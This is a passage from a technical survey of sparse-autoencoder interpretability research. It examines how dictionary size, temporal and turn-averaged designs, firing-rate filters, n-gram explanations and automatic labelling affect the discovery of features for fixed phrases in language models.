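In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over much of the general feature's role, and each of their directions included a component of "a", as happens in absorption. The largest dictionary contained both the general feature and the specific ones.

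The dictionaries differed in size and also in how many features they could use per text, which was 128 for the largest and only 32 for the other two. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from forcing the SAE to use too few features at once.

Chanin and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that adjusting size or sparsity can solve absorption. Differences in the training objective may explain part of the disagreement. A penalty on the sum of activations is lower for one merged feature (√2) than for two separate ones (2), however large the dictionary is. A fixed limit on the number of active features favors merging only when the SAE would otherwise need more features than the limit allows. Peng and colleagues' theorems assume such a limit, while Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used a penalty.

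Peng and colleagues use their theory to suggest that the features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio are composites that share a component for the region, and that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high to separate them. Their own evidence for this kind of separation comes from letter prefixes, whose directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in the largest dictionary.

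They have not tested this on the residual stream, where each token has its own vector. They also used the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for the true atomic features, so they would not have noticed any composites in it. The theory covers a specific feature that never occurs without a more general one, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". But if two features always fire together, as in the example with √2, the vectors alone don't determine whether they are one feature or two.

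Even if the theory is right, names would not have to be represented only by features for their parts. "Bridge" and "San Francisco" also describe the Bay Bridge, so a dictionary of simple features would still need something to distinguish it from the Golden Gate Bridge. The largest dictionary of Peng and colleagues contains features for individual names, such as one for John Coltrane below those for jazz and music. A Golden Gate Bridge feature could likewise keep firing on the same text while its direction lost the part it shares with Alcatraz.

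## Autoencoders trained on spans of text

The SAEs described so far, including tokenized SAEs, reconstruct each activation vector separately. Since 2025, several research groups have tried designs that link tokens during training. Most wanted features for topics and other broad properties of a text. Their results are relevant to phrase features because a design that favours topics can weaken or remove features for particular wordings.

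### Agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that a text has two kinds of properties. Some, such as its subject, stay much the same from one token to the next, while others, such as the part of speech, keep changing. A Temporal SAE divides its dictionary to match. The first 20% of the features are high-level and the other 80% are low-level. The loss has three terms:

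L = L_H + L_L + α L_c

L_H is the reconstruction error when only the high-level features are used, and L_L is the error with the whole dictionary. The high-level features therefore have to explain as much as they can alone, and the low-level features fill in the rest. Matryoshka SAEs already work this way. The new part is L_c, a contrastive loss, which Bhalla and colleagues gave a weight α of 1. For N tokens taken from different texts, let z_i be the list of high-level activations at token i and y_i the list at the token just before it:

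L_c = −(1/N) Σ_i log( e^s(z_i, y_i) / Σ_j e^s(z_i, y_j) ) − (1/N) Σ_i log( e^s(z_i, y_i) / Σ_j e^s(z_j, y_i) )

Here s is cosine similarity. The first fraction is large when a token's high-level activations resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of other tokens' predecessors. The second is large when the predecessor's high-level activations resemble those of the token that follows it more than those of other tokens.

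Suppose there are only two pairs, and each token has a similarity of 0.9 with its own predecessor and 0.1 with the other token's predecessor. Each fraction is then 0.69 and contributes 0.37 to the loss. If the high-level features had the same values everywhere, all similarities would be 1, each fraction would be 0.5, and each contribution would rise from 0.37 to 0.69. Training therefore can't minimize this term with features that never change.

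A last-token phrase feature fits badly into the high-level group. If four high-level features are equally active at two neighbouring tokens, the similarity between the tokens is 1. If a phrase feature of the same strength is also active at the second token only, the similarity falls to 0.89, and it falls again when the feature switches off. The low-level group is not penalised for these drops, so phrase features should end up there, though Bhalla and colleagues did not count them.

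Temporal SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features and 20 active per token. The loss in reconstruction was small. On Pythia, the Temporal SAE explained 94% of the variance, against 95% for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. On Gemma, it explained 75%, the same as Matryoshka and one point less than BatchTopK. Training also needs the preceding token's vector for every token, so batches have to be smaller.

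The researchers trained simple classifiers on the features to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAE did clearly better than the other SAEs on the first two tasks and about as well on the third. When the contrastive loss compared each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying the question and fell by 0.10 for parts of speech. Comparing tokens farther apart thus favoured context over local detail, at least when the classifier could use only five features.

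### A timescale for each feature

A Temporal SAE fixes in advance how many features should change slowly. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) instead determine this for each feature during training. They first found that after an ordinary SAE feature fires, the activation vectors at later tokens align with its direction more than usual. Some of this effect remained 512 tokens later in continuous documents, but it faded much sooner in documents made by joining unrelated sentences.

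The trace improves reconstruction only slightly. Adding a share of the previous token's features to a BatchTopK SAE's output removed 0.89% of the error on Pythia-160M and about 0.4% on Gemma 2 2B. The best share differed from feature to feature, which is why each feature was given its own timescale.

In a Persistent SAE, the encoder computes a sparse activation a for each feature at token t, as usual. The feature then updates a running state h, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the states:

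h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

Training sets a separate persistence coefficient λ, between 0 and 0.999, for each feature. A feature's λ rises if carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later vectors. With λ = 0.05, 95% of a new activation enters the state immediately and almost nothing remains two tokens later. With λ = 0.9, 10% enters, but half of that remains after about seven tokens.

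Most features were fast. The median λ on Pythia-160M was about 0.13, and 95% of the features were below 0.45. Luo and colleagues' examples of fast and slow features are the most direct evidence about phrases in this section.

| Model | What the feature responds to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | "U.S. Pat. No." | 0.048 |
| Pythia-160M | SQL commands that create tables | 0.0004 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Terms of software licences | 0.001 |
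| Gemma 2 2B | "all of" | 0.00001 |
| Pythia-160M | Ethnic diversity and discrimination | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Cosmology | 0.92 |

After training, the features for fixed wordings carry almost nothing forward. These examples show that a dictionary can learn phrase features alongside slow ones. They are selected examples whose descriptions scored well, so they don't show how many phrase features the dictionary contains. The fastest half of the features was easier to describe than the slowest 1%, with average scores of 0.93 against 0.84 on Pythia and 0.89 against 0.79 on Gemma.

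The Persistent SAE reconstructs activations slightly worse than an ordinary SAE when its decoder can use only a few states. Without that limit, it explains 93% of the variance on Pythia, against 94% for BatchTopK, and both explain 73% on Gemma. About 22 features fire at each token, but activations carried over from earlier tokens bring the number of non-zero states to roughly 480 on Pythia and 560 on Gemma. When Luo and colleagues let the decoder use only the 20 largest, the Persistent SAE explained 92.1% on Pythia and 68.9% on Gemma, while BatchTopK explained 92.9% and 71.7%. With 40, the Persistent SAE caught up on Pythia and came within about one point on Gemma.

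The slow features carry information about the subject of a text. Luo and colleagues joined passages on different subjects and trained a classifier to identify the subject of the current passage. Using only the slowest 1% of the Gemma features, the classifier scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A random 1% scored 0.56. After learned timescales were added to an already trained BatchTopK SAE, its slowest 1% scored only 0.55, so the features and their timescales have to be learned together.

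A simpler method did better than the Persistent SAE when the classifier could use the whole dictionary. Averaging an ordinary SAE's features over time, with λ = 0.9 for every feature, gave 0.91, compared with 0.83 for the Persistent SAE. But a decoder trained on those averages explained only 33% of the variance. A single slow timescale works well for the subject of a text but loses most of what distinguishes one token from the next.

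### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, went further and removed the individual tokens from the input. They took the activation vectors for one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an SAE on their average:

x̄ = (1/n) Σ x_t

The encoder, decoder and loss stay the same. The practical reason for averaging over turns was to reduce the amount of output. An ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token yields up to 128,000 activations for a 1,000-token turn, while the turn-averaged one yields about 128.

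Both SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. The training conversations contained 266 million tokens in 1.58 million assistant turns, about 168 tokens per turn. In a turn of this length, a phrase feature that fires once with strength 10 adds only 0.06 to the average, while a topic feature that fires with strength 1 on every token adds 1. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

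The effect on reconstruction depends on what the SAE has to rebuild. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the original vectors, so an SAE that always returned zero would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged SAE reconstructs single tokens worse than returning nothing would, so it can't replace a per-token SAE. In the nested version, half of the features learn to reconstruct the turn average, and the full set learns to reconstruct each token. The nested SAE reconstructed nearly as well as both specialised SAEs, but described turns less well than the turn-averaged SAE.

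Der and colleagues tested how well the features identify a turn and how well they describe it. In both tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, judged lists of feature descriptions for 2,000 turns not used to train the SAEs. In the identification test, it had to match one list to the correct text out of ten. It was right 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, compared with 10% for guessing. In the description test, it was given a structured summary of the turn and two lists, and had to choose the more complete list. It chose the turn-averaged features 77% of the time according to Anthropic's own account of the work. The full paper gives 80% for the same kind of comparison.

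Per-token features work better for identification because many of them represent particular words or phrases in the turn. For an outline of a blog post on car safety, for example, the per-token list included a feature for the word "design" and its inflected forms. The turn-averaged list had features for automotive advice and regulatory compliance instead. A word like "design" may appear in only one of ten random texts, while several of the texts may share a subject or style.

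The way the researchers compiled the per-token lists supports this explanation. They got 95% accuracy by ranking each feature by its strongest activation anywhere in the turn, which favours features that fire strongly on one phrase. When they ranked the same features by summed activation, accuracy fell to 87%. The SAE was the same in both cases, so the eight-point drop comes purely from giving more weight to features that fire often. Training on averages accounts for a further loss of 13 points.

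The result on description needs more caution. The summaries had 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and their writing instructions ruled out quoting or paraphrasing the turn. A feature for an exact phrase could therefore earn little credit, however accurate it was. The result also varied with the judge. In a separate comparison of four judge set-ups, three favoured the turn-averaged features 68% to 84% of the time, but Sonnet was at chance (51%) when the researchers wrote the start of its answer. A numerical comparison of the wording of features and summaries gave the same order with narrower gaps, scoring turn-averaged features at 0.663 and per-token ones at 0.617.

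Still, averaging can reveal properties that no single phrase expresses. When asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the model answered 95. The per-token list included features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged list included a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

### Shorter passages and predicted neighbours

Averaging over a shorter passage dilutes a phrase less. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on passages of 32 to 512 tokens, using Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In a 32-token passage, a feature that fires once keeps 3% of its strength, compared with 0.6% in a turn of average length. One of their designs, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average of its input passage. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring passage, which the language model processed separately.

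This separates two effects that a turn-averaged SAE combines. Learning to reconstruct an average still encourages features for any wording that survives in it, such as an expression the passage repeats. Learning to predict a neighbouring passage encourages only features for what the two passages share. A phrase that occurs in one of them is therefore usually no help, though specific wording can still matter if, for example, a licence header runs across both.

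Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary and counted those that represented a consistent meaning or function. A feature failed if a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern was enough to explain it. In the Mean-Chunk dictionary, 34.8% of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2% in the BatchTopK dictionary. Features with no clear pattern also failed, so the remainder are not all phrase features.

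The researchers also looked for features that detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", Mean-Chunk still found 66% of the cases, while the two token-level SAEs found under 5%. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the correct match in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE. The same results count against using these designs to find exact wording.

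### One feature that reads from several positions

Averaging discards the order of the tokens, and order is what defines a phrase. A design from April 2025 keeps it. The multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, present as preliminary work, uses the language model's own attention to connect positions. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict what a layer produces from what goes into it. The multi-token version works in three steps:

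1. An encoder computes each feature's activation at every position, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has a list of weights, one for every attention head in the layer. These weights mix the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature, which moves its activation to other positions.
3. A decoder adds the feature's direction at the positions where the activation arrives.

If c_h is the feature's weight for head h, and A_h(t, s) is how much that head attends from position t back to position s, the strength that arrives at t is

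g_t = Σ_s Σ_h c_h A_h(t, s) f(x_s)

In "grey lantern clause", one feature could fire on "grey" and pass its activation to "clause" through a head that attends two tokens back. A researcher could then see both where the information came from and where it went, whereas an SAE trained on the attention layer's output shows only where it went.

The formula adds up contributions and applies no threshold afterwards. Contributions from "grey" and "lantern" could therefore add up at "clause", but a large contribution from one of them would have the same effect as smaller ones from both. Detecting the whole phrase requires another mechanism, such as an attention pattern that occurs only for that combination or a threshold in a later layer. The transcoder also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why "clause" attends to "grey".

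Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Some features carried out induction, which continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of it and is one way a model can repeat a phrase it has seen only once. Limiting each feature to one attention head usually meant that two to four times as many active features were needed to reach the same error, which suggests that the model spreads the movement of one piece of information over several heads. The researchers did not compare reconstruction with that of an ordinary SAE. Training is also less convenient because it needs whole texts instead of shuffled tokens.

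Another common pattern was a feature that weighted the current token positively and the previous one negatively. Jermyn and colleagues suggest it could act as an edge detector. If such a feature responded to base64, it would activate strongly on the first token of a base64 string, marking where the string begins, and the positive and negative contributions would cancel on later tokens.

### Whether meaning changes smoothly

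Temporal SAEs assume that semantic features should have similar values at adjacent tokens. Der and colleagues object that conceptual features in per-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions, so they average over the turn and place no constraint on the tokens within it. They report this scattered firing as an observation and give no figures for how common it is.

Luo and colleagues' measurements support the objection, at least as it applies to firing. They scored smoothness by each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to how much the activation vector changed, so lower scores mean smoother features. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.15. The raw activations of the slowest features in the Persistent SAE scored 0.21 on Pythia and 0.26 on Gemma, so they were less smooth than average. These features fired unusually often on punctuation and conjunctions, where a model may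 combine information from earlier tokens. Only their running states were smooth, at 0.05 and 0.03, and the update rule guarantees much of that smoothness.

The two positions are closer than they look, because one concerns the information in the model and the other concerns when a feature fires. If a topic feature fires with strength 1 on every fourth token, its activations jump between 0 and 1, but with λ = 0.9 its state settles between about 0.21 and 0.29. The topic is present throughout, although the feature fires only intermittently. The trace that ordinary features leave in later vectors suggests that real topics often behave like this. A Temporal SAE trains the feature to fire throughout, a Persistent SAE smooths its activations afterwards, and a turn-averaged SAE ignores the gaps.

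Whether the contrastive loss reliably produces smooth features is less certain. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues reported scores of 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, where lower is smoother. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and found a similar ordering on Gemma, but on Pythia the high-level group was rougher, at 0.18 against 0.11. The two groups also did not differ clearly in how long their traces lasted.

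Smoothness is also a poor test of meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that repeated word forms can be stable over time too. A base64 feature may stay active for hundreds of tokens without representing anything about what the string encodes. But meaning can change at a single word. Jermyn and colleagues found a feature that tracks whether a passage is positive or negative, and its sign flips where the text negates a negative statement.

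Temporal Feature Analysis, a method from Lubana and colleagues, divides the information differently. An attention module estimates the part of each vector that is predictable from the preceding vectors, and a sparse dictionary represents only the remainder, which is what the current token adds. The predictable part can change abruptly if the context makes the change predictable.

This division could split a phrase feature in two. At "clause", the traces of "grey" and "lantern" came from earlier positions, so the attention module may account for them and leave the dictionary with little more than "clause" itself. Nobody seems to have tested this. The module also added about 1.07 billion parameters in Luo and colleagues' comparison, and the method explained less of the variance on Gemma than a Persistent SAE (62% against 73%).

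The survey proposes an experiment that could settle more of the dispute. It would independently vary continuity of meaning, repetition of words and the amount of new information. For example, a text could stay on one subject without reusing any words, or repeat its words while changing the subject. A feature that followed the words in both cases would be lexical, even if it was smooth.

### Phrases, encoded strings and topics

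How much of a feature's activation remains in each design depends mainly on how many tokens the feature fires on. The table shows the remaining strength as a share of the original activation, calculated from the formulas for a turn of 168 tokens. For the Persistent SAE, the remaining strength is the state at the last token on which the feature fires.

| Design | Fixed phrase (1 token) | Encoded string (42 tokens in a row) | Topic (all 168 tokens) |
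|---|---|---|---|
| Turn average | 0.6% | 25% | 100% |
| Persistent state, λ = 0.9 | 10% | 99% | 100% |
| Persistent state, λ = 0.05 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The averaged designs are the natural choice for identifying a topic, and the published tests support them. They give one short list of features per passage and detect properties spread thinly over many tokens. A Persistent SAE is better if the reader also needs to know where the topic changes.

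No study of these designs reports results for base64 or other encodings, so what follows about long encoded strings is inference. A general base64 feature that fires on every token satisfies the smoothness assumption, and a Temporal SAE could place it in the high-level group. The narrower feature for single digits switches on and off within the string and would fit better in the low-level group. A slow state would bridge these gaps but blur the ends of the string. With λ = 0.9, the state reaches only 65% of full strength after ten tokens, and about a third of it remains ten tokens after the string ends. Averaging works if the string fills much of the passage, but it can miss a short key in a long message.

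Capturing a short fixed phrase requires a design that keeps individual token positions separate, such as an ordinary SAE, the low-level group of a Temporal SAE, or the fast features of a Persistent SAE. Of these, only the Persistent SAE comes with published examples of phrase features and a number, λ, for finding them. A low λ is not enough to identify a phrase feature, because features for single words and word fragments also have low values.

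## How phrase features are selected and filtered

Most researchers have not looked for phrase features specifically. They drop features that fire too rarely, describe the rest with text patterns or automatic labels, and sometimes sort them by their weights or their effect on the output. Any of these steps can remove phrase features or hide them among other features.

### Filters on firing rate

A feature's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of the 4,096 features in dictionary A/1 were dead and that another 292 had firing rates below one in a million. They dropped both groups, which left 3,636 features. They probably lost few phrase features this way, since narrow ones such as the licence chain appear only in larger dictionaries.

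Whether a feature counts as dead depends on how much text the researchers check. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. If firings were independent, a feature that fires on one token in a million would have a 0.005% chance of meeting that definition, and a feature that fires on one token in 10 million would have a 37% chance. Phrases also cluster in certain documents, as licence headers do in source code, so a working feature for licence headers could look dead in a sample with little code.

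A fixed minimum firing rate removes more features as dictionaries grow, because the average firing rate is L0 (the average number of features active per token) divided by the number of features in the dictionary. With an L0 of 64, the average firing rate is 0.39% in a dictionary of 16,384 features and 0.006% in one of about a million.

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen feature, discards features that fire on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, then groups the rest by firing rate. The low-rate group includes features that fire on less than 0.1% of tokens in Gemma dictionaries, or less than 0.012% in the larger LlamaScope dictionaries. One of the paper's hypothetical examples of a low-rate feature responds to phrases about age.

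Some studies need frequently active features, so they filter out rare ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) looked for features specific to one language. It kept only features active on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in some language, which left 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature that fires only on the last token of a phrase could pass only if the phrase occurred more than about once every ten tokens.

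### A cut-off of one token in a thousand

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* counts a feature as active only if it fires on more than 0.1% of tokens. In the Gemma-2-2B dictionary, 7,144 of 16,384 features pass, so the results leave out the other 56%. A feature as rare as the "pone" feature in the one-layer model, which fires on 0.02% of tokens, would not pass.

This is an inference across different models. The rate for "pone" comes from a dictionary of 4,096 features and from the Pile, which contains many scientific papers. Gemma's dictionary may lack such a feature or have one with a different rate. Still, a last-token feature can pass only if its phrase occurs more than once per thousand tokens. "Of the" may be that common, but most names and set phrases are far rarer.

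The cut-off excludes features that fire too rarely to measure reliably. In the 500,000 tokens used for Gemma, a feature at the threshold fires 500 times, while one as rare as "pone" fires 100 times. In a test on 2.5 million tokens, the rarer feature would also fire 500 times.

Cho and colleagues set a much lower minimum firing rate when they removed features to measure the effect. They required five firings in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens, or about one per 105,000 tokens. The table compares these rules for two firing rates.

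| Source of the rule | Lowest rate kept | "pone" (1 in 5,000) | A rarer phrase (1 in 500,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 1 in 1,000,000 | passes | passes |
| Cho and colleagues | about 1 in 105,000 | passes | usually fails |
| *ContextBench* | 1 in 100,000 | passes | fails |
| *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* | 1 in 1,000 | fails | fails |
| Andrylie and colleagues | 1 in 10, within one language | fails | fails |

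### Turning examples into word patterns

A more direct way to find phrase features is to work out which words a feature needs. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) introduced a method for doing this automatically with single neurons. An example in *N2G* (2023), another paper on the method, is a neuron that fires on "except" only after certain other tokens. Gao and colleagues adapted the method to SAE features. Their version has four steps:

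1. Take up to 16 random examples on which the feature fires.
2. Cut each example down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token, which carries no meaning. If the feature still fires, treat that position as a wildcard that any token can fill.
4. Add a padding token at the start to check whether the position in the text matters.

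The result is a set of n-grams, some with wildcards. Gao and colleagues used another 16 examples to estimate recall, the share of the feature's firings that these n-grams match. Precision is the share of matches on which the feature fires.

Suppose a feature fires with strength 10 on "of" in "She went out in spite of the rain". Its strength is 0 when the input is only "of", 4 for "spite of", and 9 for "in spite of". The method keeps the shortest ending that reaches half of the original strength, which here is "in spite of". Replacing "spite" with padding lowers the strength to 1, so the method does not turn it into a wildcard.

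Suppose also that the feature fires 56 times in a test text, 49 times on "in spite of" and 7 times on "in defiance of", but the 16 examples used to build the pattern included only "in spite of". The table uses invented counts to compare the resulting pattern with two broader ones.

| Pattern | Held-out firings matched | Recall | Matches in the text | Matches with the feature active | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
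| "of" | 16 of 16 | 100% | 25,000 | 56 | 0.2% |
| "in [any token] of" | 16 of 16 | 100% | 2,000 | 56 | 2.8% |
| "in spite of" | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 50 | 49 | 98% |

If descriptions were judged by recall alone, "of" would be the best one, which is the same error as describing the "don't stop" feature as a feature for "stop". Measuring precision exposes this error. One wrong wildcard can also greatly reduce precision, since "in [any token] of" matches both "in front of" and "in terms of".

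The half-strength rule can understate a phrase's length. If "spite of" had given a strength of 6 instead of 4, the method would have stopped there and recorded a bigram, although the feature responds more strongly to the full trigram.

A researcher could select phrase features by keeping those whose patterns contain at least two fixed tokens and have high precision and recall. A base64 feature would probably fail this test, because patterns built from 16 random-looking strings would match few of the next 16. Gao and colleagues instead used precision and recall to compare whole dictionaries. Dictionaries with more features and fewer active per token were generally easier to describe with n-grams.

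Predicting feature activations from n-grams captures only very simple patterns. In one test, every feature's activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 small were replaced with the values predicted from its n-grams. In the best case, the model then predicted text better than a simple bigram model, but the n-grams missed most of what the SAE's reconstruction contained. A feature without a good n-gram may therefore still depend on several tokens, for example in a phrase with many variants.

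### Which examples an automatic label rests on

Most published labels come from a language model that reads some of the texts on which a feature fires and describes what they have in common. The choice of texts matters a great deal for phrase features.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the ten sentences that activate a feature most. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses 40 examples of 32 tokens each, sampled from different levels of activation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) combines the ten strongest examples with five sampled from a wider range.

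Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times. The 200 strongest firings are on "in spite of", and the other 800 are on expressions such as "regardless of" and "instead of". A label based on the ten strongest examples will probably name "in spite of", because all ten contain it. If the label is based on 40 examples spread evenly from the strongest firing to the weakest, only about eight contain the phrase, and the label is more likely to mention expressions of contrast. The broader label describes more of the feature's behaviour, but someone searching the labels for "in spite of" would not find the feature.

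A label's score also depends on the texts used to test it. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scores each feature partly on ten random sentences on which it does not fire. Few random sentences contain "spite", so the label "the word 'spite'" could get a perfect score even if the feature fires only on "in spite of". Sentences such as "she did it out of spite" would expose the error.

This pipeline also keeps a feature only if its peak activation in the evaluation text reaches a minimum strength, which excludes any feature whose phrase doesn't occur in that text. To obtain about 250 usable features per condition, the researchers sampled 300 features from the SAE for Pythia-160M but 2,000 from the SAE for the larger Apertus-8B.

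### Labels too vague to select by

Some labels omit the phrase even when the examples show it clearly. The labelling prompt in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) gives "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment" as a sample answer for a feature that fires on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A language model that follows this sample will name a category and leave out the wording.

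Other labels mention phrases without describing a phrase feature. Andrylie and colleagues label one of their English features with a list that includes idiomatic expressions, filler words, discourse markers and pronouns. The breadth may be accurate, since the feature fires on over a tenth of English tokens, but a search for "idiomatic expressions" would return a feature that responds to English in general. A label such as "multi-word phrases or clauses" is no better for selecting phrase features, because nearly every English sentence fits it.

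The word "phrase" is more informative when counted across thousands of labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a feature with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. Among features whose labels scored well, "phrase" appeared in 32.0% of the labels for stable features but only 4.1% of those for unstable ones. The word "substring" was more common in labels for unstable features (38.9%) than in those for stable ones (11.3%).

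Several of the stable features look like phrase features, including one for "so as to" and one for "no longer". Another is labelled "phrases describing characters and their roles", which describes a topic rather than specific wording, so 32% is not an estimate of how many stable features are phrase features. The result still suggests that keeping only stable features would favour phrase features over features for word fragments. It may also remove features for rare phrases, since stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

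Filters that select for meaningful features tend to exclude phrase features. Wang and colleagues' test rejects any feature that a fixed phrase explains, and it treats names and boilerplate alike. The rejected features would be a good place to look for phrase features, but a second test would have to separate phrase features from single-token ones.

### Selection by weights

Researchers can also describe a feature without running the model on any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare the feature's template with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens should activate it. They also compare its direction with the model's output weights to see which tokens it promotes. A feature passes if the ten best-matching tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

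On average, 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B pass the output comparison. These shares depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set at the median of one layer for each measure. Across 16 sets of tests on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing a selected feature changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable unselected feature in 88% to 100% of pairs.

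A phrase feature can pass this test and still look like a single-token feature. The licence feature that fires on "A" after "FITNESS FOR" promotes "PARTICULAR". If its other top tokens were "particular" and "Particular", it would pass, but the result would not show which words have to come before "A". A feature for "in spite of" would probably fail, because the next word could be "the", "his", "all" or many others.

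The input comparison can also miss words in a phrase. For a "grey lantern clause" feature, it may find only "clause". Attention heads transform the information about "grey" and "lantern" as they copy it to the position of "clause", so the result may not resemble the input vectors of those two words.

Cho and colleagues use a stricter version to find single-token features. They compare each feature's direction with every token's input vector and select the feature only if its closest match stands out more than the closest match does for 99% of the features in that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, they confirmed that all 2,872 selected features fired on the expected token at least once. This check doesn't rule out phrase features, since a feature that fired on "clause" only after "grey lantern" would also pass. For sequences of several tokens, they suggest comparing each feature's direction with a vector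 for the whole sequence.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label from a feature's direction alone. They first filtered their training labels for coherence, specificity and consistency, because labels from Neuronpedia varied widely in reliability. On features not used in training, their best model's labels agreed with the existing ones for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. The direction describes what a feature adds to the model's activations. The method does not use the feature's template, which determines when the feature fires. For a phrase feature, the label might therefore describe the phrase's meaning and omit its wording.

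### Separating phrases from single tokens

One simple measure is the variety of tokens on which a feature fires. Gerasimov and colleagues calculate it as an entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the feature's firings that fall on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that fires equally often on "weeks", "months" and "years" has an entropy of 1.58 bits. Entropy ignores the preceding tokens, as does the measure of spread that Heap and colleagues used, so a feature that fires on every "clause" and one that fires only on the last token of "grey lantern clause" both have an entropy of 0.

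Applying the same formula to the preceding token would distinguish these two features. For the phrase feature, that token is always "lantern", so the entropy is again 0. If the general "clause" feature fired equally often after 64 different tokens, its entropy would be 6 bits. No one seems to use this measure yet.

Interventions provide stronger evidence because they change the text and measure the response. The unigram activation tests on GPT-2 show which features fire on a token by itself, and *From Input to Output* (2026) adds a second step for features that do not. One feature did not fire on any of 255,994 tokens when each was the only text after the starting marker. When "Despite" was placed before the token, the feature fired on 4 of 50,000 randomly chosen tokens.

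Adding one word changed this feature's response, so the feature depends on more than a single token. It may still respond to a type of clause rather than to fixed wording. The method also requires a good guess about which word to add, since the vocabulary allows about 65 billion token pairs.

Ma and colleagues take the n-grams from text that already activates the feature instead of guessing them. They measure the response to an inserted n-gram as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation. They label a feature "token-driven" for a significant rise of at least 0.8 and "context-dependent" for one below 0.2. Reporting the responses to single tokens and to trigrams separately would show which token-driven features need a phrase.

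Changing the text before the current token could distinguish all three kinds of feature. A researcher would take examples on which a feature fires, keep the current token, and either shuffle the earlier tokens or replace them with unrelated text. The table shows the expected results.

| Kind of feature | Earlier tokens shuffled | Earlier tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token feature | fires | fires |
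| Context feature, such as base64 | fires | silent |
| Phrase feature | silent | silent |

Nobody seems to have published such a test for a whole dictionary. It would need only the examples researchers already collect for labelling, and it would work for phrases nobody had thought to look for.

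## Dictionaries with fewer features or coarser values

A small dictionary may lack a phrase feature found in a large one, even if it scores almost as well on the usual measures. Using coarser activation values and storing directions more compactly also save space. The effects of all these methods on phrase features are mostly inferred from how the methods work.

### How much of the model a dictionary keeps

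Bricken and colleagues measured how well their dictionaries preserved the one-layer model's predictions. They first set the MLP's activations to zero, which showed how much the MLP normally reduces the prediction loss. When they replaced the activations with a dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of that reduction with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072.

A dictionary 32 times larger cut the remaining gap by about three quarters, from 21% to 5.5%. Size may not explain the whole reduction, because a weaker sparsity penalty also narrows the gap. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last.

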